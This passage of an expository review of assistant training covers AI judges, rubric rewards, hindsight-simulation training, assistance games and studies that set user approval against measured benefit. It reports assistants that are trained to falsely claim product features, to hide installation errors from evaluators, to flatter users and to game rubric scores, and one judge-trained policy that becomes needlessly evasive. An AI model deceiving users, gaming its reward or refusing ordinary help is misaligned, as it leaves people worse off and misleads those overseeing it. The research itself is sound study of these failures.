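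The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human labels for both qualities. With too much training, the policies became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most answers to provocative prompts. Because people still supplied the helpfulness labels, the result doesn't show that an AI judge can replace them.

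In one experiment, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) removed the human labels. An AI judge compared 97,706 pairs of responses using principles that all amounted to choosing what was best for humanity. Crowdworkers found that the policy trained only on these labels grew steadily less helpful, and after about 250 training steps it became evasive. For example, when asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it recommended consulting trusted human experts. Adding an equal number of human helpfulness labels prevented the decline.

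The experiment did not test whether AI judges can recognise helpfulness. Its prompts tested for traits such as a stated desire for power, and its principles did not mention doing the user's task. The results support only the conclusion that this general principle of benefit did not produce a helpful assistant on its own. Kundu and colleagues also worry that such a principle leaves the judge model to decide what it means, and that decision probably depends on the model's training data in ways that are hard to trace.

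Lee and colleagues used Anthropic's early helpfulness conversations to train one policy on the original human labels (RLHF) and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model (RLAIF). They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Human evaluators preferred the RLHF policy to the starting model 64% of the time and the RLAIF policy to the starting model 63% of the time. When they compared the two policies with each other, they preferred RLAIF 52% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. These results are good evidence that AI labels can produce responses people like about as well. But the evaluators ranked responses after reading them, so the experiment doesn't measure how much either policy benefited users.

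In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that a policy can win more comparisons while giving fewer satisfactory answers. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge and compared its labels with human labels on several kinds of prompts. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they then gave the judge the correct answers and had it check each response's final answer before judging the reasoning.

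| Type of prompt | Label accuracy, ordinary judging | Label accuracy, answers checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | not changed |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |

The policy trained on the ordinary labels won 58% of comparisons with the starting model, but the share of answers that human reviewers found satisfactory fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. Many of its wins came from adding detail and explanation to answers that were already satisfactory, and some of the added detail was false. The policy trained on the checked labels still won 57% of comparisons, and the share of satisfactory answers rose to 65%.

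There were only 240 test prompts, so the fall amounts to 11 answers and the rise to 5. Other results also support the fall, since satisfaction kept declining as training on the ordinary labels continued, and scores on standard tests dropped too. Newer judges can solve far harder problems than GPT-3.5, so these accuracy figures are out of date, but the same failure could still occur with any problem the judge can't solve.

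### Grading against written criteria

In 2025 and 2026, many developers replaced the general question of which response is better with a rubric, a list of criteria that is often written for each prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. In the usual version, the reward is

R(x, y) = Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. Some rubrics also subtract points for faults.

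Each criterion is a narrower question than "which is more helpful?", so even a small model may be able to answer it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to train a policy on science questions. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters took over ten times as long and raised the score to 0.594. These figures measure how well the policies learned to meet the criteria, not whether the criteria capture what users need.

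Adding up the points is often the weak part of a rubric, because several minor items can outweigh the most important one. Suppose a rubric for the question about two medicines gives 4 points for warning against the combination and 2 points each for suggesting a pharmacist, listing side effects and explaining what the medicines do. A response that omits the warning but includes the other three items scores 0.6, while one that gives only the warning scores 0.4.

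*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in training on medical questions. A policy's score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100. Its score on physicians' criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two AI judges that saw the answers without the criteria also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

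The researchers could see the incentive before training. Naming another item in the untrained model's answers without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped related criteria so that a response earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group, and they added a condition to each group that cancelled its points. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. If we group all four criteria for the medicines in this way, extra advice no longer makes up for the missing warning, but a warning alone earns nothing.

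An AI model graded the answers against the physicians' criteria, so physicians might have graded them differently. The damage also depended on the subject. In writing and general dialogue, both AI judges preferred the policy trained on the ordinary sum.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones, then infer a response's quality from which criteria it passes and fails. This improved the average criterion score by 1.7 points over ordinary training. The method assumes that all the criteria on a list reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful if a response can be accurate but badly organised.

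Some criteria are also easier to learn than others. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a policy on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. The policy improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, and still failed some of those about content and facts. A rise in the total score may therefore come mainly from the criteria that matter least to the user.

### Prediction or application of a definition

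An AI judge can predict which answer a person would choose or apply a written definition of helpfulness. The instruction often doesn't specify which, and the two methods can produce different labels without either being a mistake. For the panicking speaker, a judge predicting the typical annotator's choice may pick the warm answer, while one that defines helpfulness as a concise attempt at the task may pick the blunt one.

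If the developer wants the judge to predict people's labels, it should be tested on how often it agrees with them, and a perfect judge will reproduce their errors. For example, if annotators can't see the store's stock and 70% of them choose the false answer about the television, the judge should favour that answer too. If the developer instead wants the judge to apply the definition "improves the shopper's decision", it should choose the truthful answer, provided it can see the stock list, even though most annotators chose the false one.

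When an AI judge applies a definition, the definition may be wrong or incomplete, as when a rubric gives too little weight to a warning. The judge may also interpret the definition differently from whoever wrote it. A judge told to maximise expected user utility still has to decide what is good for the particular user and estimate what will happen after the response.

### Are AI judges consistent?

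Expected user utility assigns each response one number, so a judge's answers should fit a single utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights, apartments and hotels in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of someone's preferences. In some questions, they asked for the most that person would pay for one option, and in others, for the change in one option's price that would make the person indifferent between two. If the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and both cost $300, raising the second flight's price by $50 should make the person indifferent.

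The researchers asked each question 15 times and fitted a utility function to the average answers. They ran nine of these tests on each model. Five models failed all nine, and the sixth failed four. The typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19–45% for hotels. In 2–13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options.

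Ford and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that direct scores and pairwise choices from the same judge measure the same thing, although they did not test judgments of responses to prompts. The study also doesn't show that AI judges are less consistent than human annotators, because it had no human data, and people's answers about what they would pay also depend on how one asks.

Some inconsistency does little harm. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare school texts by how easy they were to understand, and student essays by quality. Reversing the order of the two texts changed verdicts mostly on pairs that human raters had scored similarly. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest pairs of school texts and 96% of the furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs of school texts, but it ranked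 the texts nearly as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78%.

Overall consistency is therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge. But people can rate two responses almost equally even when one is much more beneficial, as when a confident error reads almost as well as the correct answer. An arbitrary verdict on such a pair could be harmful.

An AI judge can also be very consistent and still weigh criteria differently from people. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) compared about 27,000 human reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference with GPT-4o's and Llama 3.1's reviews of the same papers. Each review rated a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, then gave an overall score out of 10. The study estimated how each group of reviewers turned the ratings into an overall score, and how much the scores varied around that pattern.

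| Reviewers | Unexplained variation in overall scores | Mean squared difference from the human pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.14 | 5.16 |
| People | 1.25 | – |

GPT-4o was much more consistent than the human reviewers as a group, as expected when one model replaces thousands of people with different priorities. Given the same three ratings, GPT-4o's overall score typically differed from the human pattern by about 1 point, and Llama's by about 2.3. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may match human scores more closely.

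### What agreement with annotators shows

Newer AI judges often agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and human annotators judged research ideas, with ties allowed. Each model gave the same verdict as a person about 64–65% of the time. Two people agreed 44% of the time, and the two models agreed 82% of the time. Directly opposed preferences were rare, so many of the disagreements involved ties.

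A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the same response in every pair, and their choices are independent. Two annotators then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), while a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with each annotator 70% of the time, whether the majority is right or wrong. This may also explain why, in Lee and colleagues' experiment, AI labels that matched human labels only 69% of the time trained as good a policy as the human labels did.

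The high agreement between models is a problem if they make the same mistakes, because a majority vote is then no more accurate than a single judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight AI judges on advertising in AI responses and found that adding judges did not necessarily add independent evidence. The majority vote of the eight was less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

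Some errors may also favour the policy being trained. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that judges prefer their own text, perhaps because it is familiar. When the judge and the policy start from the same model, training could reward responses for resembling the judge's writing. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, human evaluators still preferred the trained policy's responses, so this bias need not outweigh the gains from training.

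The best argument for AI judges is that they can check more than an annotator has time to. A judge with the store's stock list, the source of a quotation or the answer to an exercise can correctly label pairs that would mislead most people. But a developer who chooses judges by their agreement with annotators may reject such a judge. On the television question, it would agree with only 30% of annotators, while a judge that repeated the majority's mistake would agree with 70%.

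To find out whether a judge improves on annotators, developers need cases that someone has verified independently, like the problems with known answers in Li and colleagues' study. The nervous speaker's case has no known answer. Brocai and Becker point out that even their human standard was not independently verified in this way, because teachers' ratings of how easy a text is to understand are not the same as how well students understand it.

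## Labels given before the outcome is known

The television shopper learns only after the purchase whether the store's assistant told the truth. Anyone who rates the assistant's answer before then has to predict how the purchase will turn out, mostly from the answer itself. An answer can therefore earn a good rating by leading the shopper to a good choice or by making a bad choice look good.

The annotator who couldn't see the store's stock also preferred the false answer. That annotator put the chance of an 8K television at 70% regardless of what the answer said. Most people, however, believe at least some of what they read, so training can raise ratings by changing their beliefs without making anyone better off.

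### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the difference in two definitions. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as the television having or lacking 8K resolution. Let EU(s, y) be the utility the user can expect if s is true and they act as they would after reading response y. Then

foresight value of y = Σ b(s | y) EU(s, y)

hindsight value of y = Σ P(s) EU(s, y), both summed over the states s.

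Here b(s | y) is the judge's belief after reading the response. P(s) comes from a world model, a separate model that predicts outcomes without the response as input. The response affects what the user does next in both values, but it affects the judge's expectation of what the user will get only in foresight value.

Suppose a shopper who reads the false answer, A, thinks it has an 80% chance of being true. With the same utilities and purchase probabilities as before, buying appears to that shopper to be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A shopper who reads the truthful answer, B, believes it.

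| | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 |
| B (truthful) | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 |

If judges share the shopper's beliefs and their choice sharpness β is 3, 85% of them choose A before they know the outcome and 11% choose it afterwards. Making A more convincing would raise its foresight value and lower its hindsight value, because more shoppers would buy the useless television.

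Earlier theory dealt with evaluators who see only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and an evaluator who reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the installation may have failed or the assistant may never have tried it. If the evaluator rarely suspects a hidden failure, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If the evaluator suspects hidden failures too readily, the assistant may learn to print long logs that nobody wants, just to prove that it did the work, which they call overjustification. They prove that when events fully determine what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults, compared with a truly best policy that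 doesn't look best.

Lang and colleagues also tried building the evaluator's beliefs into the reward model. This produced the best policy in three of four small test cases. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were compatible with more than one set of values, so even a correct account of the evaluator's beliefs wasn't enough. Their theory covers only the interaction itself, whereas Liang and colleagues are concerned with what the user does afterwards.

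### Satisfaction rises while utility falls

Liang and colleagues tested their idea in three simulated settings, where an assistant advised people on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the features, some of which were marked as unspecified, so the simulated user had to ask about them. The user had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chose one of the options or none.

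The researchers scored each choice by a fixed rule. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing something that failed the requirement scored −1. The score for a suitable choice was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. For example, if the two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, served as the user, the judge and the world model. For each setting, it labeled which conversation in each of 11,000 pairs gave the more satisfactory service. In ordinary RLHF it judged right after the user's decision, while in the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchased television had 8K. The researchers then trained smaller models on these labels. Llama-2-7B gave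 the following results in the shopping setting, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the judge chose | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

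An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that did not meet their requirement, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied with the service. During ordinary training, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell steadily. The labels favoured bad advice from the start, so this was not ordinary over-optimisation. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern. RLHS reversed the decline, but 0.18 is still modest, since a shopper would score 1 by buying the cheapest suitable item whenever the store had a suitable one.

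In *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up on the same trained models, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest item and counted how often it claimed the item had the feature the user wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
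| The item lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's own beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. The model had not become much more confused about the facts, but its claims depended on them less. True but misleading statements also became more harmful. A response containing one was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the user's utility before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. This result is less certain than the counts of false claims, because an AI judge decided which statements were misleading, and people who did the same task barely agreed.

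### Two hundred shoppers

A language model produced all the training labels, so the experiments might have revealed a weakness in that model rather than in people. Liang and colleagues checked this with ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the researchers also tested the trained assistants with people.

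Two hundred participants each received a shopping task with a requirement for the item. Half used an assistant trained by ordinary RLHF and half used one trained by RLHS, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

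| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were practically the same, so a company that compared the assistants by asking customers at the end of the chat would have found no reason to prefer either. The immediate rating correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the RLHS assistant but not among those who used the RLHF assistant, presumably because a truthful assistant gives people accurate information to base their rating on.

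The differences in utility and later ratings are large and highly significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each). But there were only ten scenarios, with replies generated in advance, so we know less than those figures suggest about how the effect varies from one request to another. The researchers also gave participants their requirement, and participants didn't spend their own money. Someone who really needed the television might have asked more questions or been angrier afterwards.

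### How far simulated hindsight can go

A theorem in *RLHS* supports showing judges a longer stretch of consequences. Suppose rewards arrive in steps, each counting γ times as much as the one before, and the judge sees N steps after the conversation. If ΔR is the full long-run difference in utility between two outcomes, the probability of choosing the first lies between

σ(β(ΔR − e)) and σ(β(ΔR + e)), where e = γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

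As N grows, e shrinks towards zero, and the judge chooses almost as if they had seen everything. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that later rewards count for less, and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with total reward as the score.

How quickly e shrinks depends on γ. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each step is a week. If γ is 0.9, 50 weeks are enough to bring e below 0.1, but a person with that γ gives a reward a year away less than half a percent of the weight of one today. If γ is 0.99, a reward a year away keeps 59% of its weight, and e takes 756 weeks, or more than 14 years, to fall below 0.1. This is a worst-case bound, and most of the consequences of buying a television appear within days. But much of the benefit to a novelist who gets honest criticism, or a student who learns to solve problems without help, may take years to appear, and a developer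 can't wait that long.

Simulation avoids the wait, but the simulated outcome may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than expected because the world model doesn't receive the assistant's response, so the assistant can't gain by distorting the world model's predictions. They tested a weaker world model by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes and −0.71 with ordinary RLHF.

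The argument covers only errors that the response causes. Suppose the world model wrongly gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K. Buying appears to be worth −0.4, so A scores −0.32 and B scores −0.04, and the label is still correct. If the world model gives it a 60% chance, buying appears to be worth 0.2, so A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.02, and the judge prefers the lie. The assistant can't make the world model more optimistic, but training can still teach the assistant to steer users towards options that the world model overrates.

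Showing the judge only part of the outcome also causes problems. In one test, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers at $950 and $770 had them, and the listing for a third at $584 didn't specify. The assistant trained by ordinary RLHF falsely claimed that the $584 one did, and the shopper bought it. The RLHS assistant mentioned only the $950 dishwasher, which the shopper bought. During training, the judge had seen whether the purchased item met the requirement but nothing about the others, so it couldn't penalise an assistant for leaving out a cheaper one.

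These shopping tasks are also unusually easy to judge in hindsight, because each has one requirement and a list of features shows whether the purchase met it. The nervous speaker's case has no such list. The trained models were small, too. A more capable assistant could come with a better world model, but it could also find subtler ways to mislead.

Hindsight also doesn't correct for changes in what people want. A user who loses interest in friends after months of flattering conversation may look back on those months with complete satisfaction. A judge who saw that outcome would approve of the flattery, because the user's prediction was correct and only their wishes had changed.

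### The assistance game

RLHS gives the judge better information but still rewards the assistant for the judge's approval. An assistance game rewards the assistant for the person's utility, which the assistant doesn't know. Fern and colleagues introduced such games in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The game has two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same environment. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the assistant starts with only a probability for each possible θ. At each step t, both receive the same reward, which depends on the state s, the person's action h, the assistant's action a, and θ. Their shared aim is to maximise

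J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ)], summed over the steps t.

Whenever the person acts, the assistant updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(h | s, θ).

The human behaviour model P(h | s, θ) gives the probability that someone who wants θ would do h in state s. The assistant then chooses actions with high expected reward under its belief. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a more general version in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the environment.

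A thumbs-up is another human action in this game. It can change the assistant's belief about what the person wants, but it isn't a reward. If the assistant tells the shopper that a television has 8K and the shopper thanks it and buys the television, the reward is still −1. As *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) points out, learning from preference labels is the special case in which the person's actions only provide information about the reward.

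The game also gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. For the student with the physics exercise, a hint was better than the answer by 1 with probability 0.8 and worse by 5 otherwise. If the assistant can ask first and trust the reply, it can give the hint when that is better and the answer when it isn't, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 over giving the answer at once. The question is worth asking unless the time and annoyance it causes reduce the student's utility by more than 0.8.

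*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into agents based on language models. The agent lists what the user might mean, weighs the possibilities, simulates the user's reply to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, the agent often acted first and waited for the correction. Language models played the users in these tests, though the researchers deliberately gave the agent a different user model from the one used to test it.

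### AssistanceZero

Solving an assistance game exactly is usually impossible, because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have and everything they might do. Earlier experiments used around ten goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

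A standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely learned to help. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search through possible moves. It adapts the method behind AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go.

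With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved about four actions. In a study with real players, AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero sometimes removed the other extra blocks.

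The reduction in actions is better evidence of benefit than the ratings because it doesn't depend on what players thought of the assistant. But the study doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, since Laidlaw and colleagues compared their method only with imitation. They left out RLHF because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge out of context.

They also outline how to train a chat assistant this way. One language model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would be given the task and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would earn nothing by fooling the simulated person unless it also fooled the judge. This is an improvement, but it depends on the judge. In Minecraft, the plan determines the reward block by block, but when someone asks for advice before a presentation, somebody still has to decide what counts as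 success. A mistake in that decision would train the assistant toward the wrong behavior, much as a bad label does.

### Reading people correctly

The main objection to assistance games is that they need an accurate model of human behaviour. Suppose the store's assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the shopper doesn't really need 8K. It falsely claims that a television has 8K, and the shopper buys it. If its model of people assumes that shoppers know what they are buying, it expects a purchase with probability 0.8 from someone who doesn't need 8K and 0.1 from someone who does. Bayes' rule then raises the 10% to

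(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47.

A better model would keep the figure at 10%, because the shopper believed the claim and would have bought the television either way. With the wrong model, the assistant treats the success of its lie as evidence that the lie did no harm.

More data doesn't necessarily solve this. Lang and colleagues cite a result that one can't learn both people's values and how they choose without further assumptions. The purchase could reflect indifference to 8K or a false belief about the television, and the assistant needs some independent reason to prefer one explanation.

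Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders. Models that tried only to maximise reward finished at least 96% of the house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. Models that only imitated people were too slow, finishing 13–18%. Models that combined imitation with planning finished 40–44% and generally produced the best assistants. It is encouraging that the imitation data came from only five people, but how people place blocks is much easier to observe than how they come to believe a sales claim.

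A model that predicts people's actions well may still be wrong about what they mean by them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) considers a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other allows it at the side or on top. A literal robot assumes that the person chooses as if building alone. If it starts with probability b for the correct shape and sees the person put a block at the side, its new probability can be at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.2, that limit is about 0.33, so the robot goes on to build the wrong shape, and no move by the person can prevent it.

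A robot reasons differently if it expects the person to communicate. It infers that a block at the side must mean the correct shape, because someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by putting the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step. Critics worry that such robots go wrong when people aren't trying to communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that such a robot at least responds to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. That is a good reply when a person can watch the robot and correct it, but a shopper who mentions 8K only because of an advertisement may not notice that the assistant has taken it as a firm requirement.

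*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for a person and an assistant who learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

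This guarantee assumes that the person also follows a prescribed learning method, and that the assistant sees the reward after every round. A chat assistant rarely sees either the exam result or the returned television. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but the sequence must be fixed before the first round, so the assistant can't influence it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist if an adversary can choose the preferences in response to earlier rounds. The guarantee also doesn't cover the user who now prefers the assistant to friends, even though that user is not an adversary, because the assistant helped to produce that preference.

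## What users approve of and what benefits them, as measured

In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, two assistants got almost the same ratings at the end of the chat, although one left its users much worse off. To find such a gap, researchers have to measure approval and benefit separately for at least two assistants or responses. Both measures should come from the same people doing the same task. If researchers measure approval among people discussing politics and benefit among people writing emails, the results may differ only because the tasks differ.

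Researchers who measure both approval and benefit can compare assistants, to see whether the one people like better benefits them less, or compare people, to see whether those who give higher ratings have benefited more. The comparison between assistants matters more for training, because a reward model learns which of two responses people prefer. Cheerful people may rate everything highly, which weakens the link between ratings and benefit across people but need not bias a reward model.

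### Ratings and the quality of the work

People's ratings of a model can depend more on what they hear about it beforehand than on the work they do with it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models. An opening page either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Participants then used the model to try to reproduce a picture, write a message about a job and make up funny acronyms. The best entry in each task earned a $10 bonus. Participants rated the model before and after the tasks, and GPT-5 scored their work.

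People who expected a stronger model than they got started with higher ratings than people who expected a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of the work depended on the model people used, not on how it was described. The figures below show how possible predictors correlated with the change in each person's ratings. All are statistically significant except those for quality.

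| Possible explanation | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The strong link with expectations is unsurprising, since saying that a model met your expectations is a favourable judgment of it. The weak link with quality is more informative, but the quality scores were noisy. When human raters scored some of the same work, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with each other, and GPT-5 agreed with them about as closely. If GPT-5's scores are as noisy as one person's, the measured correlation will be about 55% of the true one (√0.3 ≈ 0.55). The 0.11 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.2, still well below the figures for confidence and expectations.

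This is a problem mainly for ratings of named products. An annotator who compares two unnamed responses brings the same expectations to both.

Many people also dislike an assistant that won't give in to them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when this conflicts with accuracy or their interests. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly agreeable or strongly agreeable, or gave it no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the uninstructed version 60% and the strongly agreeable version 9%.

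Two hundred people then each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They gave the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. Both agreeable versions also scored significantly higher than the objective one, but neither scored higher than the uninstructed one. Another 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them using feedback from one of the versions. After adjusting for first drafts, the final quality differed by at most 0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with a margin of error of about 0.15.

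These results don't establish a gap between approval and benefit, because the ratings, the accuracy figures and the writing scores come from three different tasks. The raters were discussing matters of opinion, which often had no right answer. The least popular version of the assistant was also no better at improving emails. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone, so people may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement.

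### Programmers' beliefs and their working time

Programming allows a more direct measure of benefit, the time a task takes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two trials that used it. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers had expected a speedup (*Vibe Coding*, 2026), and afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster (O'Reilly). In RealHumanEval, a 2024 experiment in which programmers worked with several models, their preferences also did not correlate with their performance.

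The 2025 trial is good evidence that experts can be wrong about whether an assistant saves them time, even on their own work and soon after finishing it. Ratings of usefulness probably depend on beliefs about speed, though the two aren't the same.

The result is also out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI tended to stay out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take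 two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

Refusing paid work because it must be done without AI is a strong form of approval, and it probably reflects a real benefit, at least in part. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. An Uber is both faster and more comfortable than walking, and the trial can't separate speed from comfort.

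Reviews of the wider literature are consistent with a gap between perceived and measured benefits, but they are weaker evidence for it because they mostly compare different groups of programmers, often with different tools and tasks. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of developer productivity and related outcomes. Positive effects of AI were more common in developers' own perceptions than in objective measures. *Vibe Coding* finds a difference of roughly 70 percentage points between the largest reported gains and the smallest measured effects.

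Programmers sometimes seem to like their tools for reasons other than speed. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) describes a company survey in which developers were highly satisfied with coding assistants but reported fairly modest time savings. This could be because the assistants made their work less tedious, a benefit that time savings don't measure.

### Flattering advice after a quarrel

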